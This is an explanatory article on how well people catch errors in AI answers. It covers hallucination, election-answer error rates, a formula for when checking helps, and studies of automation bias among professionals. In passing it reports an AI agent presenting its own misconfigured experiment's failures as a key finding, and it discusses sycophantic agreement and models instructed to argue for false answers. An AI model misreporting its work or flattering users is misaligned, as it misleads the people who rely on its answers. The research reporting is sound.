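# Human judgement as a check on AI answers: catching errors and recognising extreme or one-sided outputs

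## Why do AI answers still need checking, and what makes a check worth doing?

Human checking of AI answers means that a person looks at what an AI system produced and decides whether to accept, correct or reject it. Most of these answers now come from language models, which are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model set up for conversation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every regulatory regime relies. How much safety it provides depends on how often the answers are wrong, what kinds of errors they contain, and how good the checker is.

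### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, adds one of the likelier ones, and repeats until the answer ends. The probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. No step in this process checks the finished sentence against the facts. Many chatbots now search the web as they answer, which gives the model better text to work from, but it still writes the answer in the same way.

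This explains why pretrained models get very specific facts wrong even though, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out, they rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open. Models can learn spelling from patterns that recur millions of times, but they can't work out a particular state's voter registration deadline from a pattern. Unless the training text or a web page supplies the date, the model makes up one that resembles other such deadlines. This kind of plausible falsehood is called a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue formally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that where nothing in the data separates true statements from false ones, ordinary statistical pressure will make a pretrained model produce some of the false ones.

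They also blame the way developers grade their models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a developer who tunes for high scores ends up with a model that guesses.

After pretraining comes post-training, in which developers adjust the model towards answers that human or automated raters score highly. This stage turns a predictor of text into something that answers questions, and it can make the answers truer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work in which tuning on human feedback improved truthfulness on several tests. But raters can reward only what they notice, and the same paper warns that training against an imperfect score may favour responses that sound plausible and satisfy people without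 being faithful. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, according to research that *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews. That is one root of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. (Post-training bears on how varied a model's answers are, too, which matters later for extreme answers.)

Fluency is weak evidence of correctness because a model produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, with the same grammar and tone. Confidence could in principle be a better guide if it were well calibrated, meaning that it matched actual accuracy. A well-calibrated source is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, as *The System Hallucination Scale* also reports, but users mostly get assured prose without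 a stated confidence level.

### Capable, and still wrong

The models of late 2026 are capable, even though their answers still need checking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a system that fills in online forms, researches a topic and drafts the summary, analyses scientific data, and builds a website and then tests whether its features work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task. The research group Epoch AI tried leading models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded them as it would grade an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and Epoch now partly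 automates that job.

Still, a manager would send back work that scored 65%. Hong (2026) tested the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra with four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that these two did not meet the required standard either. In the earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text allowance so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models can do. To spot this error, a reader has to know how too small an allowance affects results, because the grammar gives no sign of it.

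AI tools make mistakes even on voting rules, where every question has an official answer that anyone can look up. In autumn 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools ahead of the US midterm elections, taking its questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete searches. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were outdated or contained a factual error. For 5.9%, the fault could have misled a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

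Error rates varied widely around the average. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten, and the choice of chatbot mattered more than the choice of question. A Claude model shared first place on Epoch's tasks, so general ability is a poor guide to accuracy on voting questions, though the chatbot that voters use may well run on a different version. Citations don't guarantee accuracy either, since answers across the whole project had about ten each.

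Other work from 2026 found similar problems using different measures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study that found nearly a third of answers about voting incomplete or outdated, a broader category than factual error. States United's *AI and Elections* found the responses of ChatGPT and Google's AI incomplete and inconsistent even as accuracy improved. In Britain, around one voter in eight used chatbots for political information at the 2024 general election, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* found little evidence that using them left people less informed. These findings are compatible because a source that is right six times in seven can leave the public's knowledge intact on average and still give some voters the wrong polling date.

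### Two faults to look for

A chatbot that gives the wrong polling date has made a simple kind of error, because the question has one right answer. Many questions have no single right answer, such as whether a town should ban cars from its centre, or how serious a given ethical lapse is on a scale from one to ten. An answer to such a question can fail by being extreme, meaning far from the range or the midpoint of human answers on some stated scale. It can also fail by being one-sided, meaning that it leaves out or underweights what informed people on another side would raise, even if every sentence in it is true.

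Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 news questions to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. If a failure on accuracy means a factual error, more than half of the election answers contained no factual errors but still failed on bias or sourcing. How far the 90% figure can be trusted depends on how strictly Forum AI judged those two criteria. More generally, a checker needs a standard of comparison to judge whether an answer is extreme.

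Wrong answers are easier to count, so it makes sense to do the arithmetic of checking on them.

### The arithmetic of a check

Three numbers settle whether a check reduces errors. The error rate, *e*, is the share of AI answers that are wrong before anyone looks. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those wrong answers that the checker recognises as wrong. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of right answers that the checker wrongly rejects. Suppose that the checker corrects every error caught and replaces every rejected right answer with a wrong one. Then two groups of errors remain at the end: wrong answers that slipped through, *e*(1 − *c*), and right answers that the checker spoiled, (1 − *e*)*f*. Together:

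errors after checking = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without the check, the error rate would have been *e*. The check helps only if it removes more errors than it adds, which means *e* × *c* must be greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose a person checks 1,000 AI answers, catching 40% of the errors and wrongly rejecting 2% of the right answers. (These figures are illustrative; the next section gives measured rates.) If the model is wrong 5% of the time, there are 50 errors. The checker catches 20 and misses 30, but also turns 19 of the 950 right answers into errors by rejecting them. That leaves 49 errors, only one fewer than before the 1,000 checks. If the same person checks a better model that is wrong 1% of the time, they catch 4 of the 10 errors and miss 6, but wrongly reject about 20 of the 990 right answers. Checking then raises the number of errors from 10 to about 26.

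A skilled checker, who catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers, does far better when 5% of answers are wrong. In 1,000 answers, this checker misses 10 of the 50 errors and adds about 10 by rejecting correct answers, which leaves about 20. The table also includes the error rate from the voting test.

| Errors per 1,000 answers before checking | After the ordinary checker (*c* = 40%, *f* = 2%) | After the skilled checker (*c* = 80%, *f* = 1%) |
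|---|---|---|
| 139 | about 101 | about 36 |
| 50 | 49 | about 20 |
| 10 | about 26 | about 12 |

At a 1% error rate, even the skilled checker does slight harm. Rearranging the condition gives a break-even error rate of *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 4.8% for the ordinary checker and about 1.2% for the skilled one. Below those rates, the model's answers are better left alone unless the checker improves. As models improve, checkers need to improve too, especially by lowering their false alarm rate, because nearly all the answers they check will already be right.

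The assumption that rejected right answers end up wrong is harsh, and the result depends heavily on it. Someone who doubts a polling date and then opens the election office's website will usually find that the date was right, and will have lost only a minute. If no rejected right answer ended up wrong, false alarms would only waste time, and checking could never add errors. With the ordinary checker and the 1% model, the check reduces errors as long as fewer than about one in five of the rejected right answers end up wrong. Whether a check is useful or harmful therefore depends largely on whether a suspicious checker looks the matter up or overrules the AI on a hunch.

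People do overrule machines on hunches. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people written statements with verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector (a classifier, not a language model) and let them adjust the verdicts. Some participants had a version that was right 89% of the time. Their changes either worsened the machine's performance or made no difference. Participants departed more from verdicts given with higher confidence, especially when the verdict was that a statement was a lie, partly because they overrated their own skill at spotting lies.

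Researchers call this rejection of correct AI answers under-reliance. Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, which appears in the formula as a low catch rate. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other available evidence contradicts it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

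The table also makes checkers look better than they probably are, because it assumes their catch rate stays the same as the model improves. There are two good reasons to expect it to fall. The first is that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues from this that verifying highly accurate output can take more work as the output gets better. The second is that the easy errors disappear first. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, the engineer Chip Huyen writes that most people can tell when a first-grader's sum is wrong, but few can do so for doctoral mathematics. Similarly, a gibberish summary of a book is easy to spot, while checking a coherent one may mean reading the book. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) measured how well untrained reviewers spot false matches by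 commercial face recognition algorithms. Review reduced those errors under a range of settings, but at the strictest setting, where the software makes the fewest false matches, the reviewers' detection rate fell by more than half. The size of that drop may not carry over to prose, but the mechanism plausibly does, since errors that get past a strict filter tend to look right.

### When to skip the check

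Counting errors gives a wrong polling date the same weight as a clumsy synonym. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) instead measures errors in minutes. Suppose a fraction *e* of drafts contain an error, which takes a checker *T* minutes on average to find and *R* minutes to fix. If the checker misses it, somebody loses *H* minutes later. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of about *e*/*T*, and finding one saves *H* − *R* minutes. Checking is therefore worth starting only if *e* is greater than *T*/(*H* − *R*). If an error takes five minutes to find and ten to fix, and missing it means ten hours of cleaning up, the threshold is about 0.85%, and a model that errs more often than that is worth checking. If missing it means only half an hour of cleaning up, the threshold is 25%, and even a rather bad model is not worth checking.

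It is therefore reasonable to leave an answer unchecked when the stakes are low and a mistake would be easy to undo. Ideas for a birthday party qualify, as does a first draft that its author will rewrite anyway. A registration deadline is worth checking, because someone who misses it can't go back and register. Lijo's model leaves out false alarms, which would raise the threshold for checking when the checker is prone to them. It also counts the later harm from a mistake no matter who suffers it, and in practice that is often someone other than the person who saved time by not checking.

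To apply the rule a user has to know the error rate, and no chatbot displays one for the question at hand. Guessing too low is the expensive mistake. In Lijo's example, a worker who believes a model to be ten times more reliable than it is can save about 12 minutes a task on the clock and lose 33.5 once someone has paid for the extra errors. Excessive suspicion by the same factor costs about 7. (An experiment in the same paper bears out the direction, though with an AI system as the reviewer: told that the error rate was a tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer of nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.)

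Users learn an AI tool's error rate only slowly from experience. Models fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at others that people find hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier, so success on one question is a poor guide to the next. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people watch an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures among them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Judged by success rate alone, that chance was worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five, but the average bids were 27 and 21 cents. People bid less when the tool had failed more, but the difference was far smaller than the tool's record justified. However, they had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability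 to do so. Bids did not differ significantly by whether the failures fell on easy or hard diagrams.

The rigorous alternative is to audit the AI's answers. For the 0.85% threshold, Lijo calculates that a user would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors in any of them to be 95% confident that checking could stop. Few people will do that for a chatbot, and most will just read the answer and decide whether it looks right.

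## How often do people accept wrong answers from AI?

When people consult a chatbot and it gives them a wrong answer, they usually accept it. In the first of three preregistered experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), they did so about 80% of the time. The experiments had 1,372 participants in total, who solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot on the screen. The researchers had secretly set the chatbot to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Participants could ignore it and give any answer they liked. The researchers told online participants not to use any other aid, so the experiments measure how well people judge an answer just by reading it.

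### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

The seven puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. On the rigged puzzles, the chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o with hidden instructions) confidently gave the tempting answer and a short explanation.

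In the first experiment, 121 people worked without a chatbot and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Another 238 could use a chatbot and opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They scored 71.0% on puzzles where its advice was right, about 25 points above the people who worked alone, and 31.5% where it was wrong, about 14 points below. These scores include puzzles where participants didn't open the chatbot. When they did open it, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

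The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% when its advice was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Hurried people with correct advice still did much better than unhurried people without the chatbot.

In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who got neither money nor feedback. That is a large improvement, but they still followed wrong advice more than half the time. They scored 45.5% on puzzles with wrong advice, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle without the chatbot. Because the money and the feedback came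 together, the experiment can't show which helped.

In the previous section's terms, rejecting wrong advice is a catch and rejecting right advice is a false alarm. The last column below applies the formula *f*/(*c* + *f*) to these results to find the AI's error rate below which the rejections do more harm than good.

| Participants who consulted the chatbot | Catch rate (*c*) | False alarm rate (*f*) | Break-even error rate |
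|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | about 27% |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | about 44% |
| Second, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | about 54% |
| Third, no money or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | about 38% |
| Third, money and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | about 16% |

The formula assumes that everyone who rejects right advice gets the puzzle wrong, which is true here because each puzzle has only one right answer. It also assumes that everyone who rejects wrong advice then gets the puzzle right. Some people didn't, so the true break-even rates are somewhat higher. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which may have inflated the rejections in the 30-second row. When participants weren't given money and feedback, the chatbot had to be wrong more than a quarter of the time before their rejections fixed more answers than they spoiled. A current chatbot without hidden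 instructions is very unlikely to be wrong that often on puzzles like these.

### Is it surrender?

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and stops reasoning about the question. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone delegates part of a task but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator. Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Shaw and Nave place cognitive surrender in a larger theory that adds AI as System 3. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that System 3 influences today's decisions as much as the other two, but seven puzzles are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

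When participants consulted the chatbot on a puzzle and it was wrong, they followed its advice 73.2% of the time across the experiments, which the researchers counted as surrender. They rejected the advice and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered wrongly 7.1% of the time.

These figures are based only on people's answers, but surrender describes how they reached them. Participants who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing are counted as having surrendered. So are those who would have said 10 cents anyway, and there were probably many, since people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong and the rigged advice was always the tempting mistake. The fall in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 80% figure.

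Following the chatbot was also reasonable for most participants, even though it was wrong half the time. With no time limit, money or feedback, people averaged 51.9% with the chatbot and 46.9% without it in the second experiment, and 49.6% against 42.4% in the third. Only participants given money and feedback scored no higher with the chatbot (63.3% against 64.2%). Shaw and Nave write that surrender is "not inherently irrational", and that deferring to a statistically better system may be optimal.

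Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tried to remove this objection by using AI advice that was almost always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*. Little online text covers these details, so the model (Step 3.5 Flash) made up answers. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. With no money at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% across the experiments that measured accuracy, while average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

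Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. This made them only slightly more careful. In the last experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, participants playing for money declined 7% of the questions with AI and 39% without it. Based on their scores, they lost an average of between 6 and 7 cents per question with AI and a little under 1 cent without it.

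Marcoccia and colleagues go too far when they conclude that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the result. Nobody told participants that the tool was unreliable, and GPT-5.5 and two other leading models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly, so someone used to such models had some reason to trust the answer on the screen. The experiments still show more convincingly than the puzzles that AI advice can displace correct answers. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

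### Learning from a chatbot's mistakes

Trusting a chatbot at first does less damage if people stop once it proves unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people do stop. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, which were hard enough that they got only about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

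In the first experiment, 123 students saw the right answer after each conversation with an AI adviser. In the fifth conversation, 95% of those whose adviser had been right in the first four switched to its answer, as did 61% of those whose adviser had been wrong in all four. Among another 128 students who weren't shown the right answers, the adviser's record made almost no difference, with 90% switching after four right answers and 89% after four wrong ones.

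Participants felt unsure about those last questions, so they gave up little by switching. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. The final question was one that the participant had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, and on it the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Without feedback, 48% of participants abandoned their correct answer when the adviser had been wrong four times in a row, and 38% did so when it had a perfect record, which was not a significant difference. With feedback, 21% abandoned their answer with the bad adviser and 67% with the good one. Feedback therefore protected people from a bad adviser but made them more likely to follow a good one when it was wrong.

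People started with high trust in the adviser and lost it only when they saw the adviser fail. With everyday questions, people rarely see such failures in time. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't already know, and that the results of financial or career advice may come late, be mixed up with the effects of other causes, or never come at all.

Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to deceive, so people probably switch answers less often in everyday use than they did here. But participants showed the same lack of learning in a version where the adviser gave no argument, only a line naming one answer as correct. Far fewer people switched, but without feedback they were about as likely to switch after four wrong hints (16%) as after four right ones (19%).

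A fourth experiment, with US adults recruited online, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with humans in 65%. In the final conversation, human advisers persuaded participants 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% of the time when arguing for a falsehood, a gap of 32 percentage points. For GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%, a gap of 15 points. People seem to spot a falsehood more easily when a human argues for it weakly than when a model argues for it fluently, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

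Apart from feedback, being right and confident helped people most. Across the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that a model arguing for a wrong answer had an 82% chance of persuading someone who was right but only 50% confident, and a 60% chance if that person was 90% confident. This gives some reason to expect experienced professionals to do better, though 60% is still high.

### Guessing where a model will fail

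Even good feedback covers only the questions a user has already asked. The user has to generalise from those to decide whether to trust the next answer, and most people's experience of generalising this way comes from judging other people. Someone who can solve a college physics problem can almost certainly do primary-school sums, but that inference is less reliable for a language model.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most random pairs of questions, they left it unchanged. When they did revise it, the changes were consistent enough for software to predict them from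 the text of the questions.

The paper also shows how a better model can produce worse results. If *h*(*x*) is the share of a user's requests that consists of question *x*, and *t*(*x*) is 1 when the model answers it correctly and 0 when it doesn't, then

accuracy in use = Σ *h*(*x*) × *t*(*x*)

A more capable model has more ones in *t*, but it can also change *h*, because the user trusts it with more. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Its user notices this, gives it only arithmetic, and gets all right answers. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. Its user sees it handle the harder subject, assumes it can do all of mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem. A third of its answers are wrong. Vafa and colleagues combined their predictions of people's beliefs with real models' results.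 They found that where mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and later work only partly supports the idea that people judge a model as they would a person. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted what GPT-4o would choose in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's. That fits the idea, but predicting a model's choices may differ from predicting its errors.

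The diagram experiment from the previous section fits it less well. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, as they would with a human colleague and as earlier studies of simpler systems had found. But the average bids were nearly equal (23 and 25 cents). People's general expectations of AI, measured by questionnaire, fell slightly more after failures on easy diagrams.

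The researchers suggest that people can tolerate a strange pattern of errors if they can see it clearly, as they do with calculators, which are superhuman at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation. Their participants could see the pattern unusually clearly because the tasks were all of one kind, came in order of difficulty, and were followed by a summary of the tool's success rate. Chatbot users get no such summary and first have to notice the failures, which is where participants in the other experiments went wrong.

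### Liking an assistant

Users rate chatbots with thumbs up or down, or simply by coming back, but the chatbots they like may not be the accurate ones. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. One put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions.

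On a standard test of knowledge, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%. After a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right on 81.9% of the questions, the ordinary version on 59.6%, and the most sycophantic one on 8.7%. Arguing with a chatbot is an obvious way to test it, but a user who pushes back with a wrong idea may turn a right answer into a wrong one and mistake the chatbot's agreement for independent confirmation.

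The researchers then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first version scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. Making the model more sycophantic than usual did not increase approval, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three tests. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions.

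Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on test questions but approval in discussions of opinion, so they did not show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one. Users may also have rated the accuracy-first version lower for its manner rather than for disagreeing. Still, they trusted it less than the ordinary version, even though it was the one that kept its right answers under pressure, so users' trust is a poor substitute for checking.

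### Advice with a company's name on it

Much AI advice comes through an organisation, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's assistant, and its users are trying to get something done rather than to test the system. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews the research on how people handle false answers in such settings. It finds few direct studies, and most of its evidence comes from related tasks such as AI-assisted search and quizzes.

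The review distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it against another source, and relying on it. All 18 studies in its main table examined reliance, six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. So when a participant accepts a wrong answer, researchers usually can't tell whether the person never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check it, or checked it and missed the error, and these failures call for different remedies.

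The experiments on puzzles, films and persuasive advisers did not measure how often people check answers against outside sources. Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted to using such sources, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked anything up. Real users can check an answer elsewhere, so they may catch more errors than these participants did, but only if something makes them suspicious first. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information while the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website, and a tribunal held the airline responsible.

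A more accurate AI does not guarantee better decisions. In one medical study in the review, members of the public used leading models to work out what condition a patient might have and what to do about it. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their usual sources.

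## Do experienced professionals catch more errors, and what do they do differently?

Experienced professionals often catch more AI errors than beginners do, but they still miss many, and in some tasks experience makes no measurable difference. Results vary partly because "experience" can mean several things. It can mean domain expertise, which is knowledge and practice in the subject of the answer. It can also mean years of practice, but these are only a rough guide to expertise, since someone can do a job for a decade and never encounter the point that an AI answer gets wrong. Finally, it can mean experience with AI tools, which doesn't guarantee domain expertise, since a person can use a coding assistant every day without becoming a good programmer.

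### Radiologists reading scans

In the best-known experiment on professionals, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system without using a language model or any other working AI, and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports how often the radiologists were right.

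| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups' accuracy was within three percentage points when the AI's suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced readers, though still less than half the time. Experience therefore mattered mainly when the AI was wrong, which makes its value easy to overlook. If an AI system were wrong on one mammogram in 100, a 26-point advantage on those mammograms would add only about a quarter of a point to overall accuracy.

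Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, ran a similar test with commercial software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst) on brain scans. Nine radiologists read the same 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. On ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless.

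The program's wrong marks affected the least experienced radiologists most. Three radiologists in their first year of neuroradiology rated the harmless spots as certainly clear 63% of the time without the program and 23% of the time with it. For three board-certified radiologists the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for three specialist neuroradiologists it stayed at 63%. The beginners also gained the most from the program's correct marks, finding 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with its help.

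Each group had only three readers, so the specialists' apparent resistance to the false marks may be luck. It may also depend on the kind of error, since all the false marks were on loops, small branches and other normal features of blood vessels, which a neuroradiologist has probably seen many times. The specialists had more years than the middle group in both radiology (8 to 18, against 5 to 6.5) and neuroradiology, so we can't tell from the results whether length of practice or knowledge of these particular vessels made the difference.

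### Training in how AI fails

If experience only partly protects professionals from missing AI errors, employers might teach them how language models go wrong. A randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 recruited doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training, which covered what the models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 doctors, who each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources, but didn't have to. Half received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored each participant's reasoning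 without knowing which version that person had received.

Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. The second group's advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so the drop in performance on those cases was probably about twice the average, unless the errors also led doctors to distrust the good advice.

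The course did not make doctors immune to wrong recommendations, but because everyone in the trial had taken it, the results can't show whether it helped. A general course can teach doctors that some recommendations will be wrong, but picking out the three wrong ones still takes medical knowledge of those three cases. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested an additional safeguard on 72 doctors with AI training.

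### Rejecting right advice

Professionals also make the opposite mistake of rejecting or ignoring help that would have made them more accurate. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to GPT-4 while they worked through written cases, and left others with conventional resources. According to Sánchez, doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, not a significant difference. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

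The doctors with access could therefore have done much better by relying on the model more. They may have mistrusted it, but some of the gap may also reflect how they used it, since a doctor who asks a model a few narrow questions will get less from it than one who gives it the whole case.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, measured under-reliance more directly. They compared 47 trained tutors with 48 non-tutors recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor's remark to a student was effective praise, meaning praise for a specific effort rather than just "good job". A version of GPT-4 offered a verdict on each remark, and the researchers arranged for it to be wrong on four out of every 20.

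Chen and colleagues report that, on average, tutors made errors on 66% of the items the AI got wrong, and novices on 74%. On items the AI got right, tutors made errors on 19.5% and novices on 13.1%. However, these averages include a round in which participants did not see the AI's verdicts. Without that round, tutors accepted 70% of the wrong verdicts and novices 80%, and tutors rejected 18% of the right verdicts and novices 11%.

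Tutors caught more of the AI's errors than novices did, but they also raised more false alarms. Overall, 72% of the tutors' judgements were right when they had the AI's help, compared with 75% of the novices'. Either group would have scored 80% by accepting every AI verdict.

The higher catch rate looks like expertise at work, but it probably isn't. A checker can catch more errors just by rejecting more answers of every kind. Psychologists separate suspicion from the ability to tell right from wrong with a measure called *d*′ ("d-prime"), which uses the catch rate *c* and the false alarm rate *f*:

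*d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will reject both equally often and score 0, however suspicious they are. Someone who catches half the errors and rejects 16% of the right answers scores 1.

Experience made the tutors more willing than novices to disagree with the AI, but no better at knowing when to do so (*d*′ was 0.40 for tutors and 0.41 for novices). This fits the round without AI, in which tutors judged 70% of the items correctly and novices 71%. The tutors were 22 years old on average, and everyone had just taken the same short training module on praise.

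### Professionals outside their knowledge

Programmers can often work out for certain whether a piece of code is right, which seems like an advantage in catching errors. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested how well 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, judged assertions written by older OpenAI models. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't.

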